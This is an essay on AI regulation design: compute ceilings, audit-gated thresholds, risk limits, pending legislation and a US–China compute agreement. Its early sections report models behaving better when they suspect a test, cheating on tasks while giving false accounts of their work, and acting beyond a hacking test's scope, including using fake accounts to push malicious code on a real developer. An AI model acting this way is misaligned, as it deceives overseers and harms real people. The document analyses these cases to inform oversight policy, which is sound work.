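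The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure measures suspicion, and a model that suspects a test does not mislead anyone if it behaves as it always would.

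Anthropic's measure comes closer to what an examiner needs. The company examines a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. It found reasonably strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, an examiner can't correct the test results.

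*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that compared how often models cheated on a task with an obvious shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. An examiner who announced the test to the newer model would have seen only about a fifth of its usual cheating.

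This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the newer model's results elsewhere are consistent with it. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that peralice tried. It seemed to lie, exaggerate and take advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. peralice nearly dismissed some of the detected cheating as errors by the automatic grader because the model's account of its work was so convincing, but a closer look showed that the account was false.

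Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the dangerous models recognise the audit and behave well enough to fail only 10% of the time, as safe models do. The detection rate then falls from 80% to 45%, and 6.4% of the runs that pass are dangerous. If all the dangerous models do this, that share rises to 10%, the same as with no audit.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks a situation isn't real. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 attempts the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

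Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the challenge in a simulated copy. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

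Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such a result as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nobody would be hurt. That seems right for a legal audit, because a model that talks itself into believing its victims are imaginary could also do so outside a test. A developer could argue that the result should not count, and developers have a strong interest in the milder explanation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its models' earlier break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests.

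Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the newer models are more aware of being tested. An audit law would have to treat these explanations differently, since better training is a reason to pass a model and greater awareness of testing is a reason to distrust the test.

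Examiners could look for the answer in the written reasoning that models produce as they work. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. An audit law could at least require developers to report how a model's behaviour changes when it has more reason to suspect a test. A large change would count against the model even if its official score were excellent.

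### A standard nobody can meet

If tests are this unreliable, a cautious legislature might require developers to prove that a model is safe. In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, critics of a long pause warned that such a requirement could stop development indefinitely. The main fear about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even under close examination. No existing method can rule this out, so developers would not meet the standard within six months and might not meet it for decades. Until they did, the law would effectively ban training, even though it formally allowed it.

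The overhang could make such a ban last even longer. After two years of refusals, the first approval could allow a 25-fold jump, so officials would have good reason to hesitate, and the jump would grow as they waited. Temporary restrictions have become permanent before. For example, Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

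Judging by METR's October review, Anthropic's models would have failed in July if the law had required confidence that a model was not misaligned, even though the reviewers thought the risk was low. Anthropic has also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, according to a list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

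An unattainable standard would be acceptable to someone who thinks a model that hasn't been proven safe is quite likely to cause a catastrophe. They would want development to stop until the science improves, even if that takes decades. People disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is without that proof, and how much is lost by waiting.

Those who want neither a ban nor a formality could require a low enough level of risk instead of proof of safety. Lifland and colleagues suggest that several outside assessors, each with employee-level access, estimate a company's risk for a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require it to stay below a limit. In their example, each of three frontier companies may run roughly a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover per month, for a total of around 40%. They call this enormously high and compare it with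 the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But they think even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve when AI is improving very fast.

A limit of this kind can be tightened as methods improve, and it gives developers a reason to choose safer designs. But nobody can check the risk estimates against events in time. If assessors put the monthly risk at 1% and it is really 3%, there is a 69% chance that a year goes by without a catastrophe. Averaging the estimates removes some of the assessors' individual mistakes, but if a model deceives all of them, they will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also expect companies to press the assessors for favourable estimates.

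A safety case can make the reasoning behind such an estimate easier to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into eight main claims, held with different degrees of confidence. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unknown misalignment affecting its behaviour everywhere, but only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A regulator could accept most of such a case, reject one claim and ask for better evidence on that point. This would give the developer a clearer next step than a demand for proof.

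A deadline would keep the regulator from delaying a decision because it is overworked or afraid of blame, but it wouldn't produce missing evidence. A useful deadline would therefore require the regulator to give reasons for its decision and, if it refused, to state what evidence would change that decision. If the regulator could not name any, legislators would at least know that they had a ban and could debate it as one.

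### What a compute ceiling offers instead

A compute ceiling avoids these disputes because an inspector only has to check how many FLOP the training run used. The result doesn't depend on which inspector the developer gets, and a model can't make its training run look smaller by behaving well in a test, though a developer might falsify its records.

Another advantage of a compute rule, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that it applies to every frontier company equally, whereas a government could abuse a system based on judgments of risk to punish a company it dislikes. Someone who distrusts the government more than the developers might prefer a crude ceiling for that reason alone.

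The drawback is that a ceiling limits runs by size regardless of how dangerous they are, so it stops a safe run slightly over the limit and allows a dangerous one slightly under it. If a company's staff caught a model from a permitted run trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, a regulator with audit powers could make the company withdraw the model and find the cause. Under a ceiling alone, the company could keep using the model.

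A ceiling also doesn't allow developers more compute for making a model safer. A company that spends heavily on monitoring, or uses a less efficient design because people can follow the model's reasoning, has the same limit as a careless rival. Under an audit, it could earn permission to use more compute, as long as the examiners could tell that its model was safer.

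## Ceilings that rise only when audits are passed

A law can combine the two methods by limiting the size of training runs and raising the limit only after models at the current size have passed an audit. Developers then know in advance how large a run they may attempt, as they would under a schedule, but the limit does not rise if nobody can show that the latest models are safe.

### A shared calendar

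*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted online, would put every company that trains cutting-edge models on the same timetable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The plan assumes that a rush to superintelligence would end in catastrophe, that stopping development indefinitely is unacceptable, and that safety researchers need to work on models close to the cutting edge.

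| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before January 1 | Companies file a plan for each model they want to train |
| January 1 | The regulator raises the size limit, and training begins |
| June 30 | Last day to submit a model for the joint assessment |
| July to December | The regulator tests the models |
| December 31 | Companies may start selling the models that passed |
| The following year | Researchers study those models and build new tests |

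In its filing, a company says how it expects the model to behave and which results would make it halt the run. To pass the audit, the model has to behave as predicted and show no sign of misalignment, deception or other unsafe behaviour. Even a harmless surprise therefore counts against the company, which rewards companies that understand what they are building. A company could protect itself by predicting very little, so the regulator would have to reject vague filings.

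During the tests, outsiders, including competitors, would get limited access to try to show that a model is unsafe. A company that has fixed a fault in its own model knows where to look for it in others. But it also benefits if a competitor fails, so the regulator should reproduce any reported fault before acting on it.

If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next rise until one does. Model sizes two to three generations old need no oversight. Approved models face few restrictions on use, much as American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions other than the one it was approved to treat.

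The plan's wording fits two schedules. The limit could rise every January, with researchers studying one generation of models while companies train the next. Or it could rise every second January, after a year set aside for study. The slower schedule fits better with the plan's aim of giving researchers time to study one size before anyone trains the next. But if developers' capacity keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold between rises, and the regulator would have to either raise the limit in enormous steps or let the gap between capacity and the limit widen. The calculations below use the yearly schedule.

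### Last year's tests on this year's models

The plan depends on tests designed around one generation of models also working on the next. That is plausible if the generations are close together, but they may be further apart than the change in the size limit implies. If the limit rises fivefold in a year and methods improve tenfold (Ho's best guess), the new models have 50 times the effective compute of the old ones. The regulator might see some models in between, because companies can submit more models of the old size trained with newer methods, but the plan doesn't require them to.

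A test that works on one model can also fail on a closely related newer one, as peralice's comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. An examiner who had checked the test on the older model would have had little reason to distrust it on the newer one.

Mistakes also matter more under this plan than in an ordinary audit, because one approval can raise the limit for everybody. If five companies submit dangerous models, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Every company could then train at the next size, apparently including those whose models had failed.

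Requiring three approvals before the limit rises would cut that chance to 6%. It would rarely delay safe models. If five safe models each had a 90% chance of passing, at least three would pass 99% of the time. The value of this change depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. Leading companies use similar methods, so examiners who miss a fault in one model may miss it in all five.

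### Progress that doesn't need a larger run

The plan also assumes that more compute drives much of the progress in AI and that regulators can measure compute fairly objectively. The second assumption is safer, because Ivanov's estimate suggests that models can improve about half as fast as usual even when the quality of pre-training stays the same.

*Rolling Thresholds* acknowledges several of the resulting gaps. It doesn't address dangers from models trained with far less compute than frontier models, and it leaves open whether approval should cover how people run a model as well as the model itself. Approval would at least have to lapse after substantial further training. Otherwise a company could get a weak version approved and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

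Exempting old sizes widens the gap. If each generation is five times as large as the last, a size two generations old is a twenty-fifth of the newest approved size. A year later, the exempt size is a fifth of the newest approved size at that point. With methods ten times as efficient, an unsupervised run could then have twice the effective compute of the model that has just passed. At Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold progress a year, this would take about two years, by which time the plan would have exempted that size anyway.

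By then the world would have some experience with models of similar ability. But the regulator approved particular models after testing them, and a new model with the same ability could have worse safeguards or different goals.

One reader disagreed strongly with the plan's account of training costs and danger. The plan's author thought the main objections were that the policy doesn't directly regulate algorithmic progress and that new algorithms leak easily. A comment cited Sky-T1, a reasoning model from early 2025, as evidence that compute thresholds are unreliable.

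The author conceded that companies could use better methods to get around the limit, but doubted that regulators could do much about it. Regulators can probably control how much compute companies use and run existing tests on models, but the author would not trust them to recognise an important new algorithm. Compute is also measurable, so a rule can allow a little more of it each year, while algorithms have no comparable scale.

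The plan describes the pressure on companies to find better methods as both a benefit and a risk. Progress based on theory may be safer than blind experimentation, and a company that understands its models can predict their behaviour better. But a much better method could also produce the sudden leap that the size limit is meant to prevent. Which effect is larger depends on whether the regulator learns of the method before a company uses it in a full-size run. The filing could help if companies had to report any large efficiency gain they found in smaller models.

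### Does a common date remove the reward for haste?

Under the plan, a model finished in February goes on sale the same day as one finished in June, so a company gains no sales by cutting corners to finish a run in a month. It can also use fewer chips by running them for longer. At 30% of full speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 1.3 million H100s to finish in 30 days, but only about 260,000 to finish in 150.

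The deadline still puts some pressure on companies. The regulator assesses models submitted after June 30 in the order they arrive, so a company that is a week late could wait behind the whole first group. This gives companies a strong reason to skip final checks in June. That incentive would be weaker if a company could keep its place in the group when it reported a newly discovered fault.

The more serious problem is that the plan requires approval only for commercial use, and companies now have other valuable uses for a new model. A company that finishes on March 1 could use its model for its own research for ten months before the approval date, while a rival that finishes on June 30 would get only six. If that research helps to build the next model, companies gain as much from finishing early as they did before, though the gain no longer comes from sales.

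A reader raised a more extreme version of this objection. Near superintelligence, a company might exceed the limit with no intention of submitting the model, because it could use the model internally or gain a huge commercial lead by doing existing work with 10 to 100 times fewer resources. The plan's main defence is that the largest training runs are so expensive that a company would be foolish to do one if it couldn't sell the result in the United States. This argument was stronger when developers recovered a model's cost mainly from customers. Today they may recover much of it by using the model to speed up their own research.

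Requiring approval before internal use would fix most of this. The company could still test the model and study its safety, but could not use it to help develop a successor. But a finished and possibly harmless model might then sit largely unused for most of a year.

A common date also brings all the work to the regulator at once, because companies will want to start as soon as the limit rises. The plan accepts this and would have staff design tests in one half of the cycle and run them in the other. A team that needs a month for each audit could handle six models between July and December. With ten models, the regulator would need a second team to meet its deadline.

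### A regulator that never approves

A reader also expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as models approached superintelligence, because every one of them would be at least somewhat dangerous. To guard against this, the plan requires the regulator to keep to the published calendar, and regular approvals in the early years should establish approval as the norm. The law would also limit what the regulator may judge, excluding, for instance, a model's politics.

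Another argument for the plan is that a company can at worst be delayed, because every size becomes exempt from oversight after two generations. This protects a company that the regulator treats unfairly while approving its rivals. But a new generation requires an approval, so if the regulator refuses everyone, the refused size never becomes exempt.

Counting in years instead would close that loophole but create a worse one. If companies had failed their audits because nobody knew how to control models of that size, the exemption would eventually let them train such models with no oversight. It seems better to let the freeze continue, as long as the regulator has to give reasons for each refusal.

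### After a failed round

According to *Rolling Thresholds*, the calendar avoids overhangs because a new maximum applies after every step. That maximum does stop developers from using all their capacity at once. It doesn't stop the unused capacity from accumulating. If the largest feasible run grows g-fold a year, the limit normally rises by the same factor, and m rounds fail, then:

overhang added by failed rounds = m × log₁₀(g)

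If developers' capacity grows fivefold a year, each failed round widens the gap between that capacity and the limit by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The following table assumes that the limit equalled developers' capacity on the day it last rose, and that each failed round freezes the limit for a year.

| Failed rounds in a row | Capacity when the limit next rises, relative to the old limit | Gap left after an ordinary fivefold step | Yearly tenfold steps needed to close the gap |
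|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | None | None |
| 1 | 25× | 5× | 3 |
| 2 | 125× | 25× | 5 |
| 3 | 625× | 125× | 7 |

Ordinary increases in the ceiling never close the gap left by a failed audit, so a single failure in the first year leaves developers able to use five times the compute that each later limit allows. If capacity and the ceiling's normal step both grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of new chips, two failures would leave a 6.3-fold gap instead of a 25-fold one.

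After a failed audit, the ceiling's next step should be no larger than usual. A 25-fold step would close the gap immediately, but researchers would have to test the new models with methods they had tried only on models a twenty-fifth of the size. A false alarm isn't a good reason for a larger step either, because wrongly failing several safe models would show that the regulator's tests were poor.

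An ordinary step means accepting a lasting one-year delay for each failed round, and a gap that the government has to police. If that becomes too hard, the limit could rise more often in smaller steps. Two rises a year of about 3.2-fold each would raise it tenfold a year. But the regulator would need to test models in about three months, and the plan allows a shorter testing period only if the tests can be just as reliable.

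A failed round does not have to delay the next rise by a full year. Suppose every model fails on December 31, one company repairs its model, and the regulator approves it the following September 30. If the limit rises that day, capacity is about 17 times the old limit, compared with 25 times if everyone waits until January. But an immediate rise rewards the company that finds the quickest repair, which may not be the best repair. Raising the limit at the start of the next quarter would keep a common date without wasting most of a year.

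The plan leaves open who would choose the size of the step and whether the regulator should be able to adjust the limits with notice. It suggests the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as models for the regulator's governance. Staff would have to sell relevant investments and wait before taking jobs in the industry. Even so, the pressure for a large step will be greatest after several failures, when companies have the most unused capacity. The law should therefore set a maximum step in advance, let the regulator choose a smaller one, and leave any larger one to the legislature.

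### A larger allowance for an approved safety case

The rolling limit stops rising for the whole field when every model fails its audit. Calero suggests a milder link between safety and compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. A company would get a higher cap on its yearly R&D compute if the regulator approved its safety case for managing faster progress. This would give companies a reason to do safety work beyond any benefit to sales.

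For example, a company might have a cap of 100 units of compute and earn another 25 with an approved case. If the safety research behind the case used 20 units, and these counted towards the cap, the company would still have 105 for everything else. A bonus of 10 units would leave it with only 90, so a company interested solely in capability would ignore the offer.

A company that is refused the bonus keeps its ordinary allowance. This reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal and makes it easier for officials to say no. But a company with a poor safety record can also keep training within the ordinary allowance, so that allowance has to be low enough to be acceptable for the least careful developer. A rolling limit can start higher because it stops rising when models fail.

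Calero prefers a general slowdown to detailed safety rules partly because experts disagree about what protection would be sufficient, yet his proposal needs an official to settle that question when approving safety cases. He also notes that licensing with a strict enough safety case could work like a hard cap on training compute. The bonus is less risky than such a licence because wrongly refusing it doesn't stop development. Granting it by mistake is still dangerous, since that speeds up a company that shouldn't have been trusted to go faster.

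### A monthly limit on risk

Lifland and colleagues propose a monthly risk limit, which ties permission to safety most directly because it needs no compute ceiling. The outside assessors would judge a company's plans for a coming period, so they would consider a very large training run before it began. A company with years of unused capacity would have to show that using it all at once was safe.

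Their illustrative limit of about 1% a month follows from the total risk of around 40% that they think achievable while the United States stays ahead of China. They spread it over the 18 months that full-speed development would take to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Three companies that each run a 1% risk for 18 months add up to 54 company-months:

total risk = 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

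But slowing development also lengthens the dangerous period. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If American companies used that whole year, the period would last 30 months, and the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.57% a month. A regulator who wants to limit total risk therefore needs a limit for the whole period as well as a monthly one, and has to divide the total limit again if a fourth company reaches the frontier.

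The limit would also depend on what other countries do. The group would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. That may be realistic, but it would let companies take larger risks just when an international race made those risks more likely.

Assessors would need to agree on what they were estimating. More than a billion deaths would be easy to recognise as a takeover, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive's inability to shut down the company's own data centre, is more useful but harder to define. The group also points out that METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimates, so assessors would first have to develop a skill that nobody has demonstrated.

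Even accurate risk estimates would miss some problems. A company may keep its own risk low while leaving its models easy to steal or distill, which helps less careful developers. A company that only has to keep next month's risk low also has little reason to fund alignment research that takes years. Lifland and colleagues worry that a badly run scheme could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. They therefore put the scheme last in their sequence, after a temporary pause and either limits on how companies divide their compute or a rule against using new models for AI research.

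It makes sense for a government starting now to set a compute limit first and keep it in place while assessors practise. Their early estimates could inform decisions about raising the limit before such estimates replace it.

### The SAFE AI Act

Congress now has a draft bill that could support several of these designs. Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs*, had set out the main elements two weeks earlier, including safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties.

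The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three federal bills, ahead of MONITOR and FRONTIER.

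It is also the first of them to directly address the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could make companies specify and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

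CAISI could bound inputs with something like the rolling limit, raising permitted training compute each January if enough models had passed their audits. A bound on the growth of capabilities would also cover gains from better methods, but a company might discover only after training that its model had exceeded the bound. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company could keep the model for research, release a weakened version or do neither.

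The clause that Hashim and colleagues quote doesn't set a rate of increase or link an increase to a passed test. It also has companies specify the bounds, so how far CAISI could insist on tighter ones is open to argument. A later administration could use the same power to allow almost any pace of increase. Congress could tie increases to tests more firmly by writing into the bill that a bound may loosen only after a set number of models have passed, and by capping the size of each increase.

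Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. The sponsors' November announcement describes this as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger. Most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027.

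California might act sooner, since its regulator's wider powers under SB 27 would begin in July 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow absolute limits on capability as well as speed limits. The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

The 18-month wait would not create an overhang, since companies could use all their capacity in the meantime. But if CAISI measured growth from the largest model that existed when the rules took effect, companies would have a reason to do a large training run just before then. Nardo chose a past date to remove that incentive. At fivefold annual growth, a last-minute run could be about eleven times as large as the largest one feasible when the bill passed.

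## Evasion, repeal and developers outside the limit

An overhang does no harm while developers obey the limit and governments keep it in place. But a larger overhang gives developers more reason to cheat and rival governments more reason to withdraw, and progress by developers outside the limit strengthens both incentives.

### Why a growing gap invites cheating

Suppose a government fixes the ceiling at the most training compute the leading developer can manage, and every developer's capacity grows fivefold a year. On the first day, nobody can break the ceiling. Two years later, the leader could break it with just over 4% of its chips while the rest served customers as usual. A developer that began with a twenty-fifth of the leader's capacity could now reach the ceiling too. The leader would also have much more to gain from breaking the ceiling, because it could train a model with 25 times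 the legal compute if it used all its chips.

Inspection also gets harder. To rule out a violation after two years, an inspector has to account for about 96% of the leader's chips and watch many more companies. If the ceiling had doubled every year instead, the leader would need 16% of its chips to break it and could train a model at most 6.3 times the legal size. A rising ceiling is therefore easier to enforce than a fixed one, but enforcement still gets harder as long as capacity grows faster than the ceiling. Penalties have to grow too, because a fine that exceeds the value of a model twice the legal size may be less than the value of one 25 times the legal size.

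Under an audit rule, a developer that expects to pass is already allowed to train at full capacity, so hiding a run would save it only the time and cost of the audit. A developer that expects to fail has a strong reason to hide its run, and its model is the one examiners most need to see. If the government repeals the rule, training compute jumps only at developers that had failed the audit. But while the rule is in force, inspectors have more runs to find each year, because training above a fixed audit threshold keeps getting cheaper.

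A large gap also gives countries reason to fear each other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a deal under which unused compute and methods pile up for years. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. A government that suspects a rival of planning this is tempted to act first, even if it would prefer the deal to last.

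### When one country slows down

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months in AI capabilities. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, longer than the current lead, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distill and no new American algorithms to use or steal. That implies progress at a third to two-thirds of the usual speed. These figures are judgments, and Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take only about six months.

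Lifland and colleagues think that slowing AI development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead of China when its lead matters most. American companies are far from secure against theft by a foreign government, so China might steal superhuman AI right after they build it. China might also adopt similar limits because it wants safe development too. If it doesn't, Lifland and colleagues say, the United States can speed up again before China takes over.

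Belrose argued in 2023 that progress in countries without a pause limits how long other countries can keep theirs. As rivals catch up, political pressure to lift the pause grows, which makes it difficult to end gradually. She also expected some companies to train models remotely on foreign hardware, and the least safety-conscious researchers to work for foreign developers, perhaps without leaving home.

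The option to speed up again makes this problem worse. If the United States held a fixed ceiling for a year and then dropped it because China had caught up, its developers could train models with five times as much compute as the old limit allowed. If the ceiling had tripled during the year, they could use only 1.7 times the latest limit. The United States would need unused chips to speed up, however, so a government that keeps a large reserve of them for an emergency is deliberately keeping an overhang. A rising ceiling leaves a smaller reserve, but American companies also lose less ground before they need it.

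### Low and high ceilings

Stein-Perlman replied to Belrose that many of her objections apply to a low ceiling but not to a high one. For illustration, he supposed that without intervention, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 through a run of 10³⁰ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake. A ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably avoid those problems and would still delay powerful AI, because developers would have to wait for better methods.

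At 30% of full speed, 100 H100s can do a training run of 10²³ FLOP in about 39 days. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 3.9 million H100s working for 100 days. Very few organisations could attempt a run that large, and they would have trouble hiding it. A high ceiling would also take trailing countries longer to reach.

Since nobody knows how large a training run would produce powerful AI, Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that started at around 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 and doubled every year. It would now stand at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly below the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so it would only just have begun to restrict the largest runs. Such a ceiling is easy to maintain, but it restricts no training runs for years and offers no protection if dangerous abilities appear below it.

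He wanted export controls to slow other countries, and noted that those countries also slow down when American companies publish and share less. He thought American rules might apply abroad, for instance by barring foreign companies from employing US nationals. But he said it was crucial how long China would need to catch up, and he wished people knew how long that would take.

### Plan A

An international agreement could remove the deadline that a rival sets. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends how the United States and China could make one. It is written as a story that runs to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains the main steps.

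The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make these chips, and all are in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. These companies may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides check that they comply. The governments then look for existing chips using sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

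The chips go into licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other country may inspect. Devices installed there show both governments what the chips are doing, but would take another one to two years to develop. Companies also publish their training methods so rivals, academics and regulators can look for unsafe practices.

From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they halt at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in secured data centres and use huge numbers of them for alignment research. In the story, this research succeeds and superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the halt can last longer if the research doesn't succeed.

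A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that the halt could last. He thinks millions of AIs at the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. Under the plan, governments would have to stop these AIs from researching superintelligence while letting them do almost everything else.

### Cheating on a shared limit

China or the United States might hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and train a dangerous model in secret. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a median estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces its members to react, at around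 20%.

Recent experience suggests that chips are hard to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. That much hardware in one place could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice the Astra estimate. Plan A would have an advantage over export controls, because China would help search for hidden chips and American inspectors could visit its data centres. But China's help would be unreliable if its government wanted to cheat, since it would be searching for chips it had hidden itself.

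How long a small hidden project would need to catch up with the leader depends mostly on how fast methods improve. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, starts from an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, if the leader made no further progress, a cheater with 10% of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the same cheaters would need one year and two years. At Gundlach's 1.6-fold, they would need about five and ten.

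A deal that restricted research would probably slow progress. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he is much less sure about decades. Publishing all research, as Plan A requires, helps both inspectors and cheaters. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of the world's progress under full publication, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy it considers.

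Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement fear that researchers will discover a method efficient enough to reach superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would not help. One of these readers suggested restricting what researchers may publish, as the United States does for sensitive military technology. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if their drawbacks can be reduced.

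A government that could cheat might still choose not to. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If both hold back, the eventual risk is only 10%. The country is better off racing if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. So neither side gains by breaking a deal it trusts the other to keep.

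This depends on both governments believing in the danger. A president who thinks the extinction risk is 1% may consider only the potential gains, which become easier to achieve as the overhang grows.

### How long would the deal last?

Past arms-control agreements suggest that a deal might last a while, but that nobody should count on decades. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years. Russia suspended the last one in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. These agreements ended largely because of wider political conflict. An AI agreement could end the same way even if nobody had cheated, and its overhang would then become available just when relations were at their worst.

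*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or almost 7% a year if the risk is the same each year. Two treaties are weak evidence of the true rate, but it would have to be far lower for a government to safely ignore what happens after a breakdown.

Plan A deliberately adds compute, which makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. With more chips, developers can use less efficient methods that are easier for people to oversee, such as models that reason in readable text. Chips are also easier to keep out of hidden projects than algorithms are. But according to Forethought, the plan would multiply the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Companies would also know about powerful banned methods and could use them immediately if the agreement collapsed.

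Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway burst of automated AI research about five times faster. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure applies one uncertain ratio across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so it is only a rough guide. But even if the speed-up were much smaller, human institutions would have very little time to respond.

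How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If a runaway burst was coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly makes things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a burst, the deal could create the danger.

### Destroying the unused compute

Under the plan, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American staff would destroy the chips in Mongolia before China could seize them, and Chinese staff would do the same in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. Each country would keep a smaller protected reserve, proportional to the compute it had before the deal.

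The arrangement is meant to return both sides to roughly where they started. Forethought doubts it would work in a crisis. If a runaway burst takes days, inspectors would have to detect it within hours, possibly while millions of expert-level AIs search for flaws in the monitoring. The cheater could also copy its best model to another site before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them.

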